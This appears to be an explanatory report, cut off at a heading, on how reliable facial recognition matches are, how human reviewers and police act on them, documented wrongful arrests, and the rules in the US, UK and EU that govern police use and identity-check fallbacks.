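| Method | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
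| Software alone | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Average everyone with the software | 0.962 | 0.874 |
| Average only people close to the software in accuracy, and use the software alone for the rest | 0.969 | 0.947 |

When the researchers averaged each person's judgments with the software's, about a quarter of the pairs did worse than the software alone. An agency therefore needs to know how accurate each reviewer is before it can use the method well.

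A second set of answers, from 184 people judging 20 pairs, showed the same pattern with a different network. In that set, a person could score up to 0.188 below the software and still help, so the limit has to be measured for each task. Phillips and colleagues chose each limit and measured its benefit on the same answers, so the gains would probably be smaller on new cases. Current algorithms are much more accurate than the study's two networks, so on good photographs few people may now score close enough to the software to help.

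Still, the averages beat the software, whereas participants who saw an algorithm's verdict and then made the final decision usually did worse than the algorithm. The experiments used different faces and algorithms, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people are better at giving an independent opinion than at deciding when to overrule a machine.

### How to organise a review

Researchers have tested having reviewers judge a pair of faces before seeing the software's verdict, and the results are mixed. In one experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people judged pairs with the software's verdict on screen, or judged first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. The software was right 92.5% of the time.

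| Errors as a share of all decisions | Verdict shown at once | Judge first |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, software right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Person and software both wrong | 2.1% | 2.8% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. When people who judged first were right and the software was wrong, they kept their answer 84% of the time. But in 1.9% of all decisions, they had independently made the same mistake as the software, so they received no warning. Letting people choose whether to see the verdict did not improve overall accuracy either. In another experiment, 80 people asked for it in 27% of cases and then tended to follow it, whether it was right or wrong.

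Judging first leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before the software could influence them, which is an advantage for police work that these averages don't capture. An agency could send disagreements to another reviewer instead of asking the first one to reconsider. This is an inference, since the experiments did not test such a rule.

**Reviewers should not see the similarity score, at least at first.** The evidence for this is indirect. In earlier experiments by Kokje and colleagues, showing a similarity score beside the software's verdict raised accuracy by about one percentage point. The gain came only when the software was right, and the score made people more certain without helping them catch the software's errors. Mueller and colleagues compared showing only a score with showing only a verdict, in a task where 10% of the pairs were mismatches. Accuracy was about the same,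 but people who saw only the verdict were more biased towards "match" and more overconfident about pairs near the threshold. If reviewers must see something from the software, a score is therefore better than a verdict alone. Neither study tested hiding the scores on a candidate list.

White and colleagues suggest putting known matches into candidate lists to measure how often staff miss them, though they did not test the idea. An agency worried about false matches could also add strangers whom the software scores as likely matches. This would measure each reviewer's errors and make false matches less rare, which should help reviewers catch them if Papesh and Goldinger's result holds for lists. Reviewers who know that some candidates are planted also have a reason to doubt each one. The planted faces would have to be as convincing as the software's real mistakes, and checking them would take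 up reviewers' time.

**Reviewers could be allowed to answer "not sure".** Edakoth and colleagues offered this option but counted it as "different people", so their experiment does not show whether it helps. Hua and colleagues' results suggest it would help a little. Before seeing the verdict, people were right 57% of the time when they said they were guessing, 63% when they answered "probably" and 74% when they answered "definitely". Leaving out the guesses would remove about a quarter of the answers and raise accuracy on the rest from 65% to 68%. The option might do more to protect against automation bias, because people who were guessing changed their answer to match a wrong verdict 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who were sure.

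**An agency could add a second, independent reviewer.** Phillips and colleagues tested averaging two people's ratings, which worked best when the researchers chose the pairings using known accuracy. The best set of pairings scored 0.973 on the larger set of faces, compared with 0.946 for random pairings. An agency might instead require both reviewers to accept a match, which these experiments did not test. If the two made unrelated errors at the rates Edakoth and colleagues measured in the strictest band, they would both accept only 4% of false matches, but also only 45% of true ones. In practice they would accept more false matches than this, because a close lookalike is likely to fool both. The second reviewer should not know what the first one decided, because in the experiment by Howard and colleagues, a label that volunteers believed came from another person swayed them as much as one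 from a computer.

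## What has happened when police acted on uncertain matches?

Laboratory experiments measure how often people accept a false match, but not what happens to the person wrongly matched. The broadest evidence on that comes from a November 2026 report by HMICFRS, the official police inspectorate for England and Wales. The report covers retrospective facial recognition, in which police search a database with pictures taken earlier, such as CCTV stills. The UK government asked for the inspection after the National Physical Laboratory found bias in the police algorithm.

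### What the inspectors found

Police ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and about 216,000 of them (74%) returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a firm that sells face comparison software. That share is higher than the 56% that police chiefs recorded before they briefly raised the threshold in 2024. The 74% includes every search that returned a candidate, whether or not any candidate was the right person.

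Police guidance treats a match as intelligence, meaning a lead for further investigation. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), drawing on the Guardian's account, quotes the finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some made too few other enquiries before acting on a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they acted inappropriately.

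These findings weaken the police case for a low threshold, which depends on a trained operator and an investigating officer both checking the faces, and on officers finding other evidence before they act. The inspectors found that officers sometimes acted on the match alone. They gave no rate, but if this happened in one of every 1,000 searches that returned a candidate, there would be about 216 cases a year.

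Some users also uploaded unsuitable pictures, including blurred ones and ones with several faces. If a picture shows several faces, the software may search for a bystander. A quality check could easily prevent both problems by rejecting such pictures before the search runs.

Police forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so people who should no longer be in the database could still come up as candidates. They also failed to log some uses of the technology. Without a record of the search, someone who becomes a suspect through a false match may never find out why, and the force can't learn from the mistake.

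Pete Fussey, the former police adviser who had criticised the lower threshold, told the Guardian that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny and that the inspectors had found investigators taking the computer's suggestions at face value. Ben Russell, the facial recognition lead for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said that forces remain committed to using the technology responsibly and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its potential.

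### The regulator's audits and the Scottish review

The ICO, the data protection regulator, audited five forces and published its conclusions in August 2026. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the ICO made 107 recommendations and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. The forces needed clearer senior responsibility, better training, better records of where images came from, and checks that their systems were accurate.

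Compliance was better for live cameras than for retrospective searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. One likely reason is that a live deployment is a planned operation with a named officer in charge, while retrospective searches are spread across many investigations.

The audits checked whether forces followed data protection law, not how many matches were correct. In a survey described in the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), 53% of respondents named accuracy as a top factor in regulating police use, and 35% named officer training.

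A joint review published by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that 81 of the 4,006 searches Police Scotland ran in 2023–24 (2.02%) gave a match or lead. Of the 81, 57 came from the Police National Database and 24 from a separate national database of child abuse images.

In Scotland, 2% of searches gave police something useful, and in England and Wales, 74% returned at least one candidate. If both rates held for the same searches, about one in 37 searches that returned a candidate would have given a lead. This is only a rough illustration, because the years, forces and mix of searches differ, and officers may not record every lead.

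The low Scottish figure doesn't mean that the algorithm was wrong 98% of the time, because many of the people searched for had probably never been in custody, and others may have had photographs that the software could not use. Computer Weekly reports that the review found a "sizeable portion" of custody images were not searchable, and Police Scotland blamed a software fault that saved pictures below the recommended size. A search can therefore miss a culprit whom police have already photographed, and an investigator who doesn't know this may give too much weight to the other people it returns.

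### Four arrests

**Robert Williams, Detroit.** In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop, and police later searched a state photograph database with a blurred still from the shop's camera. The software ranked an expired driving licence photograph of Williams ninth. A security contractor, who had watched the video but not witnessed the theft, then picked Williams from a set of six photographs. Police arrested Williams at home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

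At about the time of the theft, Williams had posted a video from his car on the way home from work. Officers could have learned this by asking where he had been. They should also have been cautious because the software had ranked eight other people as more similar to the thief than Williams.

**Robert Dillon, Jacksonville Beach.** The officer who applied for the warrant had the "93% match" described earlier. According to the complaint, the officer did not have the other candidates or their scores, and so could not see whether Dillon stood out. Witnesses also picked Dillon from a photo line-up.

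The distance between Dillon's home and the restaurant was already evidence that he was the wrong man, and phone or bank records could have settled the question before the arrest.

Detectives in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a woman who had used a fake military identity card to withdraw money from banks. A facial recognition search returned Angela Lipps, of Tennessee, as a possible match, according to the local broadcaster WDAY. A detective compared bank footage with her driving licence and social media photos, and wrote that her face, build and hair appeared to match.

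US marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. Fargo police first interviewed her in December, after her lawyer had obtained bank records showing that she was in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away, at the time of the frauds. Prosecutors dropped the case five days later. She had been in jail for more than five months, although the evidence that cleared her existed before her arrest.

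**Alvi Choudhury, Southampton.** In January 2026 Thames Valley Police arrested Choudhury over a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles from his home. A retrospective search had matched CCTV footage with his custody photograph, which was on file from an earlier arrest that led to no charge. Police held him for nearly ten hours. He told the Guardian that the man in the footage looked about ten years younger.

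The force said the arrest was based on its officers' own visual assessment after the match. The officers therefore carried out the human check that police cite as a safeguard, and it failed. Asking Choudhury where he was on the day of the burglary could have raised doubts without an arrest.

In all four cases, a person compared the faces after the software did. A second comparison adds little when the software has picked someone who looks like the culprit. Suppose the software's candidate has a 10% chance of being the culprit, and a witness would pick the real culprit from a line-up 60% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, being picked raises the candidate's chance to 40%. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike half the time, being picked raises it only to about 12%.

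These figures are invented, but the reasoning also applies to the detective in Fargo and the officers in Thames Valley. An agency can make a face comparison more independent by hiding the software's result, but it can't remove the resemblance that produced the match. Location, bank records and alibis don't have this problem, because looking like a suspect doesn't affect where somebody was.

### How many people have police wrongly arrested?

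By January 2025, The Washington Post had found eight people in the United States who were wrongly arrested after a false match. It concluded that basic police work, such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos, would probably have cleared most of them before their arrest. Later published counts were nine or more by March 2026 and over a dozen by June.

Each count is a minimum, so the counts don't contradict one another. The increase between March and June may include earlier arrests, because cases often become public long after the arrest. Williams's became known after about five months and Lipps's after about eight, while Dillon filed his complaint almost two years after the officer applied for a warrant. Counts can also differ in whether they include people who were questioned or charged but not jailed.

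The true number of wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches is unknown, partly because no national body in the United States keeps a count. Police do not always tell a suspect that the case began with a facial recognition search. Prosecutors may drop a weak case without finding out why the police chose the wrong person, and defendants who plead guilty to a lesser charge rarely get to challenge the identification.

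The known cases also tend to involve people who could prove they were elsewhere. Lipps had bank records, and Williams had a video. Someone who was home alone a mile from the crime would have a much harder time showing that the match was wrong, and might be in prison as a result. The public record therefore probably leaves out the cases where the error did the most harm.

Case reports show how errors go uncaught, and their similarity is good evidence that the same weakness recurs. They can't show how often such errors occur. Measuring that would require the number of arrests that followed a search and a reliable way to tell which were wrong. A dozen errors would be 1.2% of 1,000 such arrests but 0.012% of 100,000.

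In Britain, the police chiefs' documents recorded no wrongful arrests from retrospective searches by November 2025. Choudhury was arrested about two months later. If forces don't log all their searches, the lack of recorded cases was never strong evidence that none had occurred.

### What London's live cameras show

Live facial recognition, which checks passers-by against a watchlist, has a better record. POST reports that 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using it as of March 2026. After an alert, an officer decides what to do and must have reasonable grounds to make an arrest, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*.

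The Metropolitan Police judged 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 to be true. The ten false alerts were about 0.5% of all alerts, but about 0.0003% of the slightly more than three million faces the cameras scanned.

| Question | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How often is an alert wrong? | 10 of 2,077 alerts | about 0.5%, or 1 in 208 |
| How often does a scanned face cause a false alert? | 10 of about 3.1 million faces | about 0.0003%, or 1 in 310,000 |

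An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the first rate. The second is useful to passers-by who want to know their risk of being wrongly flagged, and to anyone planning a deployment. It will look tiny for almost any system, because hardly anyone who walks past a camera is on the list.

The choice between the two rates has misled people before. In 2019 Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, of the University of Essex, reviewed six of the force's early trials and could verify only eight of 42 alerts as correct. The force preferred to give its error rate as about one in 1,000 faces. Both figures could be true, but only the first showed that most alerts were unreliable. By the first measure, London's recent record is much better.

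The force decided which alerts were true, so the 0.5% depends on its judgement. If 50 of the alerts it accepted were wrong, the rate would be 2.9%, still much lower than in 2019. The figures also leave out people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, according to the force's own annual report. Ten is a small sample, but if two-fifths of the passers-by had been Black, at least eight of the ten would have been Black by chance only about 1% of the time. The ethnic make-up of the watchlist could explain part of the result, because people are mostly mistaken for others of the same ethnicity. Few people are wrongly flagged overall, but the risk may still be unequal.

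Police also affect who is exposed to errors when they choose whom to check. In South Wales, officers can photograph someone in the street and search for their face. Bot Mutiny reports that ethnic minority people made up 24% of those selected for these checks in 2025 but about 7% of the population.

Records from other places are harder to compare with London's. Western Australia Police scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial, made 122 arrests and had nine incorrect alerts, or about one per 153,000 faces, according to Bot Mutiny. If every arrest followed a separate correct alert, at most 7% of alerts were wrong, but the exact share depends on how many correct alerts led to no arrest. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police calculated the error rate.

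Biometric Update reports that in a National Physical Laboratory test, the software Essex Police uses gave one false alert per 5,700 people with a watchlist of 18,000 images and one per 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800. London's rate was lower, at one in 310,000, but its police use different software and settings, so London's record doesn't show that another force's cameras are equally reliable.

Officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works to reduce knife crime, near London Bridge in February 2024 after a live camera alert wrongly matched him to someone on the watchlist. He said they held him for about 20 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and let him go only after he handed over a copy of his passport. The error harmed him far less than a false match harmed Lipps, because he could offer other proof of his identity on the spot.

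### What police gain

Police and ministers argue that errors must be weighed against the crimes that facial recognition helps to solve. The Home Office credits it with helping to catch thousands of dangerous criminals a year. According to the department's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023), a retrospective search can identify a suspect in minutes instead of about 14 days. A quick lead can matter a great deal when a violent suspect is at large or investigators are trying to find a victim.

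London police made more than 1,300 arrests using live facial recognition cameras between January 2024 and September 2025 (Storer, 2026, *The UK is deploying facial recognition and AI tools at scale*). In a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed cameras fixed to street furniture and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. One of those arrested, a registered sex offender, received a two-year prison sentence (SC Media, 2026, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*). The force planned to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

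Gikay (2026), a legal scholar at Brunel University, told a Home Office consultation that both kinds of search have proved effective, including for finding people wanted by the courts. Forces are using live cameras more. Jacques (2025), in *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*, cites a consultancy's count of 613 live deployments since 2015, 76% of them in 2024 and 2025. The 613 deployments scanned 13.3 million faces.

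These figures show that the cameras find wanted people, but not how many more people police catch because of them. Not every arrest leads to a conviction, and officers would have found some of the same people by other means. A fair estimate would compare similar areas with and without cameras, and count the officers' time in both. Similarly, the claim about 14 days covers only how quickly police get a name, not how often the name is right.

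Even so, the evidence supports the police more strongly for live cameras than for retrospective searches. Someone on a watchlist may already be the subject of a warrant. The officer then only has to check that this is the person named in it, which usually takes minutes. In a retrospective search, the match may be the only reason to suspect someone. Officers then have to establish who was in the picture and whether that person committed the crime, and they can't do either by comparing the two faces again.

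## What do rules require before police act on a match?

Police policies on face recognition generally treat a match as a lead, not as proof of who someone is. They differ in how good the picture must be, who checks the result, what other evidence officers need and what they must tell a court.

The New York City Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (February 2026) covers searches of the department's own arrest and parole photographs. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Policy* (February 2026) covers a state police unit that runs searches for other agencies. Live cameras need different rules because the person is usually still nearby. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) defines the steps that police forces in England and Wales take after an alert.

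| Stage | New York | Indiana | UK live cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | A specialist turns away unsuitable pictures | Analysts assess quality and suitability | Officers consider glare, poor light and similar problems after the alert |
| Minimum score | None in the search procedure | The manufacturer maintains the thresholds | A threshold triggers the alert, but the guidance gives no figure |
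| Reviewers | A specialist, other specialists and a supervisor | An analyst, who "should" also ask a colleague | One officer, with the camera operator's help if needed |
| Before an arrest | Other evidence that the person committed the crime | Further investigation | Reasonable grounds |
| Record | A report in the case file | A log of every search, with audits at least once a year | A record of each deployment and its outcomes |

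### Checks on the picture and the candidates

In New York, an investigator sends the picture to a trained specialist, who asks for another if its quality is "not suitable". The policy doesn't define "suitable", so the specialist decides. A measurable minimum, such as a number of pixels between the eyes, would be easier to audit.

New York's specialists may crop, rotate or brighten a picture but may not change the features of the face. Indiana's analysts may also enhance a picture, normally after searching with the original, and they must work on a copy and record each change. New York's rule seems safer, since at least one AI enhancement tool has increased errors in tests.

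New York's search procedure sets no minimum score, so the software can return candidates even if the person has never been arrested in the city. Indiana's policy has the manufacturer maintain the thresholds along with the rest of the software, and doesn't specify who at the centre should choose them. This omission is strange, because choosing a threshold means weighing the harm of each kind of error, which the manufacturer is poorly placed to do for a police search.

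Both policies therefore depend heavily on reviewers. New York's specialist picks a candidate and sends it to other specialists, and a supervisor gives final approval. The reviewers presumably know that a colleague chose this face, which weakens the protection because that choice can sway them. If the reviewers disagree, the supervisor tells staff to keep looking for a match. The policy would be more cautious if it treated disagreement between trained reviewers as a reason to give no name.

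Under Indiana's policy, analysts "shall" compare the images in line with their training but "should" submit likely candidates for peer review. Elsewhere it uses "shall" and "will" for duties, so an analyst could probably skip peer review without breaking the policy. Another of its rules is better than New York's published procedure. If the analyst finds no likely candidate, the requesting agency learns this but doesn't receive the rejected faces, so an investigator with no other leads can't go back to them.

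Detroit police may run facial recognition searches only for suspects in violent crimes or home invasions, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, whereas New York's policy allows a search for a suspect in any crime. Detroit's searches fell from 100 in 2023 to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, after lawsuits over three wrongful arrests and a 2024 settlement that led the city to tighten its procedures. All nine searches in 2025 were for Black men or boys, and one produced a lead.

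Limiting searches to serious crimes fits the principle that weak candidates are worth pursuing only when missing the culprit would do great harm. Nine searches are too few to tell whether Detroit's leads have become more reliable. Even if only 2% of searches produced a lead, as in Police Scotland's figures, there would be about a 17% chance of getting at least one lead from nine searches. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's police board, is content with the low number of searches and told BridgeDetroit that the technology should be a "last resort".

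An officer near a live camera has much less time. After an alert, the officer decides whether to approach the person, taking account of "subject factors, system factors and environmental factors". These include a head covering, glare, the algorithm itself, and the person's sex and ethnicity. The officer needs to know how the algorithm performs for different groups, but the guidance doesn't explain how to weigh that in the few seconds before someone walks away. The harm from wrongly approaching someone can be limited if the officer checks the person's identity before doing anything else.

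### How much other evidence is enough?

Under New York's policy, a match "does not by itself establish" grounds even for stopping someone. Before an arrest, the investigator must use other evidence to establish probable cause, the American legal standard of a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed the crime. Indiana's centre tells other agencies that its results are not a positive identification.

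This rule makes sense because it lets police use a weak match that may be the only clue to a serious crime, while protecting the person from the consequences of a match that nobody has checked. But it doesn't specify how much other evidence an investigator needs, and weaker matches should require more.

In the earlier example, where 5% of the people searched for are in the database, a candidate returned at an FPIR of 1% has an 83% chance of being right. To raise that to 95%, an investigator needs evidence that is four times as likely if the candidate is the right person as if they are not. Without a threshold, the top candidate has a 4.5% chance of being right, and the evidence would have to be about 400 times as likely. The word "corroborated" could describe either case, although the second needs evidence 100 times as strong.

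Some evidence also looks like corroboration but adds little. New York's investigators must run a background check on a possible match. But the department's collection includes only people who have faced criminal charges, so every candidate has been arrested, and an arrest record alone doesn't help show that a candidate is the right person. A record for the same type of crime would help a little. If 20% of the people in the collection had been arrested for robbery, compared with 60% of the robbers police search for, a robbery arrest would raise a candidate's chance of being the robber from 10% to 25%. An innocent person who looks like the robber could also have a past robbery arrest.

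The best corroboration, such as bank records or stolen goods in the person's possession, doesn't depend on the person's face or presence in the database. Investigators should also look for evidence that the candidate is innocent, even when the rules require only corroboration.

### When a witness sees the machine's choice

In a photo line-up, a witness looks at a suspect's picture among pictures of fillers, people whom police know to be innocent. Police normally choose fillers who fit the witness's description of the culprit. But a suspect found through a face search may resemble the culprit much more closely than fillers who only have the same hair colour and build. An honest witness may then pick the suspect because no one else in the line-up looks as much like the person they remember.

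The witness's choice partly repeats the software's judgement, so it isn't fully independent evidence. Studying the suspect's photograph can also affect the witness's memory. The witness may later recognise the face in court from the photograph rather than from the crime, and may be more confident than before. Asking the witness again therefore can't undo this effect.

The NYPD says it has never arrested anyone "solely" because of a face recognition result, but that can be true even when the only other evidence came from showing a witness the matched person. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025. *The New York Times* reported that a face search had produced his name and that the victim then picked him from a photo line-up, although she had described a man about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter.

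There are several ways to limit this problem, and they work differently:

- **Independent evidence before the line-up.** The 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit bars Detroit police from holding a line-up because of a face search alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime. The settlement also bars arrests that rest only on a search and the line-up that directly followed it.
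- **A blind administrator.** Psychologists who study eyewitnesses recommend that the officer running a line-up should not know which person is the suspect. The officer then can't give the answer away, even by accident. This doesn't stop the suspect from resembling the culprit more than the fillers do.
- **Closer fillers.** Police could fill the line-up with people who look as much like the culprit as the suspect does, perhaps by taking faces from the same candidate list that belong to people who were in prison on the day of the crime.
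- **An early description.** The witness can describe the culprit's height, build, voice and marks before seeing any photograph. Police can then compare this description with the candidate, since a face search doesn't take most of these features into account.

Closer fillers could make a witness's choice much stronger evidence. In the earlier invented example, being picked raised a candidate's chance of being the culprit from 10% to only 12%, because a witness would pick an innocent lookalike half the time. Now suppose all six people in the line-up are lookalikes, and the harder task cuts correct picks from 60% to 50%. If the culprit is absent and the witness picks somebody 60% of the time, each person has a 10% chance of being picked. Being picked then raises the candidate's chance of being the culprit to about 36%, so the candidate is still more likely to be innocent than guilty.

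Detroit's requirement instead keeps the case from depending on the line-up, though it doesn't make the line-up more reliable. If other evidence has already raised the chance that police have the right person to 50%, a pick from the flawed line-up raises it only to 55%. The requirement is the most important of the four safeguards, and the others are worth adding because they take little effort.

### What police tell the court

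An officer's sworn statement may be all a judge sees before signing an arrest warrant. The judge can't consider a weakness in the match, or evidence that points to someone else, unless the officer includes it.

The central claim in Robert Dillon's case is that the warrant application left out important facts. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), it omitted the poor quality of the picture, Dillon's denial and the physical differences between him and the suspect. It also omitted a search of number plate records, which indicated that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county on the days around the incident. The complaint argues that no reasonable judge would have found probable cause with all the facts. The police department could have followed the rule "a lead, not proof" in its investigation and still misled the judge about what the investigation had found.

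Under New York's policy, if a supervisor approves a match, the specialist puts a report in the case file with the picture and a warning that the match is not probable cause. The police give information from the search to the prosecutor, who passes it to the defence under the ordinary disclosure laws. The policy's list of what goes in the report doesn't include the other candidates or any disagreement between reviewers. The policy also doesn't require the investigator to tell the judge who signs the warrant how police found the suspect. A defendant may learn about the search only after being arrested, too late to avoid time in jail.

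Indiana's centre logs each search and records who received the results. These logs help auditors find misuse, but they help an arrested person only if the defence receives the information.

### The Kentucky ruling

In early November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, applied the US Constitution to an arrest allegedly based only on a face recognition match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports Alain Vizcay Osorio's allegations. Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, relied only on face recognition to identify Osorio as the man who tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. Police arrested and jailed Osorio, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Osorio sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. The Florence police already had a policy that a match is only a lead.

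Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime. He also found "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. That finding matters because a warrant usually protects the officer who obtained it, but much less if the officer got it by leaving out important facts.

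Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He argued for qualified immunity, which shields American officials from lawsuits unless they violated a clearly established right. Meredith rejected the argument at this stage and let the case proceed.

A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges, and Kilmer can still contest those claims with evidence. Other federal judges may find the reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it, and an appeals court could disagree. Still, officers now have a warning that a department's internal rule may also be a constitutional one. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

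The ruling concerns an *uncorroborated* match, so a detective who also has a witness pick the suspect from a line-up could argue that the ruling doesn't apply. Courts would then have to decide whether evidence that depends on the match can corroborate it.

### Europe's two-person rule

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include remote biometric identification systems, which identify people from a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database. This category excludes systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as those at passport gates.

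Article 14(5) bars the system's user from acting on an identification unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to the Act's preamble, one of the two may be the person operating the system, and automatic logs of the two checks could be enough. It is therefore unclear whether the second person must be unaware of what the first decided. If not, the rule may provide much less protection than two independent judgements would.

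The article also exempts police, migration, border control and asylum authorities from having two people confirm a match where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A government could argue that a second check takes too long when an officer has seconds to stop a wanted person. That argument is much weaker for a search of last week's CCTV footage, but the wording allows the exception there too. The rule may therefore be weakest for the authorities that can do the most harm with a false match.

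Article 26(10) covers police searches that take place after the event, which the Act calls "post-remote" identification. It has four main requirements:

- Police must not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone, such as an arrest, based *solely* on the system's output.
- When police search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must get permission, either beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court.
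- Police must not run untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person.
- Police must document each use in the case file and make the record available to regulators on request.

The permission rule does not apply when police first identify a possible suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exception probably covers a search with a shop camera's picture of a burglar, and searches of this kind are the most common. The rule therefore matters mainly when police already know who they are looking for and want to find that person in other footage.

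The ban on relying "solely" on the output has the same weakness as the American rules. In Alvi Choudhury's case, Thames Valley Police said that officers had based the arrest on their own visual assessment after the match. A European force could likewise argue that its decision rested on human judgement as well as the software. If courts accepted this, the ban would do little, because nearly every search already has a reviewer. Courts should instead require evidence that someone could have gathered without looking at the face again.

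The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both articles. Biometric Update reports that the EU has since provisionally agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Both the European Parliament and the member states' governments had backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for these systems. That would give European police more than a year to prepare. Until then, people wrongly matched by software must rely on national law and existing data protection rules.

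### Britain's planned law

Britain has no law written specifically for police face recognition. In November 2026 the government announced that it would introduce one, after a consultation that closed in February. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises a law with specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies that use biometrics. The law would also set up a single independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

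According to the Home Office announcement, the law would also require police to use the technology only proportionately and on the basis of intelligence. Developers and forces would have to show through independent testing that the technology is not biased by age, gender or race. The government would write a code of practice for the police in consultation with the new body, which could ask a court to ban a force that seriously broke the rules from using the technology.

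The announcement does not mention thresholds, so it leaves open who will set them, whether forces must publish them and what rate of false matches is acceptable. The College of Policing's existing guidance for live cameras says only that the threshold should keep false alerts to "an acceptable level". The omission is serious because the dispute over the Police National Database was about the threshold. A requirement to test for bias wouldn't settle such a dispute unless forces then had to use a threshold that passed.

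Writing a match threshold into the law would be a mistake, because scores from different algorithms are not comparable and a good threshold for one database can be too low for a larger one. The code of practice could instead set a maximum false positive identification rate (FPIR) for each demographic group, measured on a database as large as the real one and with pictures like those police use. Forces would choose a threshold that meets the limit, publish it, and retest it whenever the software or database changes.

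William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He said he had seen differences in how police forces run live cameras, and asked how national technical and operational standards would emerge and whether the new body would have enough resources. Liberty, a civil liberties group, had asked in its consultation response, *New Legal Framework for Law Enforcement Use of Biometrics* (2026), for a law inspired by the EU AI Act, with a list of permitted purposes and independent authorisation.

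As of mid-November, the government had not put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. Until a law and code are in force, British police must work with what the Home Office calls a "vast patchwork" of legal requirements, and whether individual officers follow the rule that a match is only a lead depends on their training and supervision.

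## What should people be offered when an identity check fails?

At a passport gate, bank or benefits office, the person being checked is present, says who they are and usually wants the system to confirm it. This differs from a police search, where the person in the picture has usually not asked to be identified. Most people who fail identity checks are telling the truth, and they are harmed because they can't travel, work, open an account or collect food.

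*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the part of NIST's rules for US federal agencies that covers proving who a new applicant is, allows a face matching system to reject up to one in 100 genuine comparisons. If 10 million people applied, 100,000 could fail their first attempt. What happens to them depends on the fallback, the route open to people who fail the main check.

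### Five responses, from quick to slow

People can be offered **another photograph**, which takes seconds and fixes blur, glare or a turned head if the system tells them what to change. It won't help when the cause is lasting, such as an old reference photograph or a facial injury. If 1% of genuine people are rejected on the first attempt and half of those failures have lasting causes, about 0.5% of genuine people will fail however many times they try. If every failure were random, only one in a million would fail three times in a row.

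Each retry also gives an impostor another chance. NIST's rules for logging in to an existing account allow ten failed face scans in a row if the system also checks for fake faces such as masks and photographs. After that, the person must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt, and after 100 failures the system must switch face login off. If one stranger in 10,000 matches by accident and attempts are independent, a stranger who used all 100 would have about a 1% chance of matching, but most strangers would have a lower chance and a close lookalike a much higher one. The rules require the person to hold a physical device, such as a registered phone, so a matching face alone is not enough.

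**A second biometric**, such as a fingerprint, can help someone whose face has changed, but only if the service already holds one to compare. If either trait is enough to pass, an impostor's chance of passing is roughly the sum of the chances for each trait. Requiring both roughly adds together the chances of rejecting the right person. The same NIST rules forbid voice matching for login.

The person can show a passport, log in to an account that a bank has already checked, or enter a code sent by phone or post. Under the enrolment guidelines, a code sent to a phone lasts 10 minutes and one posted within the mainland United States lasts 21 days. Someone who has no phone or has just moved house may be unable to receive a code.

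People can be offered a check by a trained member of staff, who can listen to an explanation, such as a recent change of name, and look at unusual documents. This costs more and may mean a long wait or a journey.

The service can delay its decision and keep the application open while the person finds better proof. The US guidelines allow a "continuation code", which lets someone who started online finish at a counter. Whether a delay is acceptable depends on what the person has to go without in the meantime, so a service may need to provide the benefit first and finish the check later.

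### What the US guidelines require

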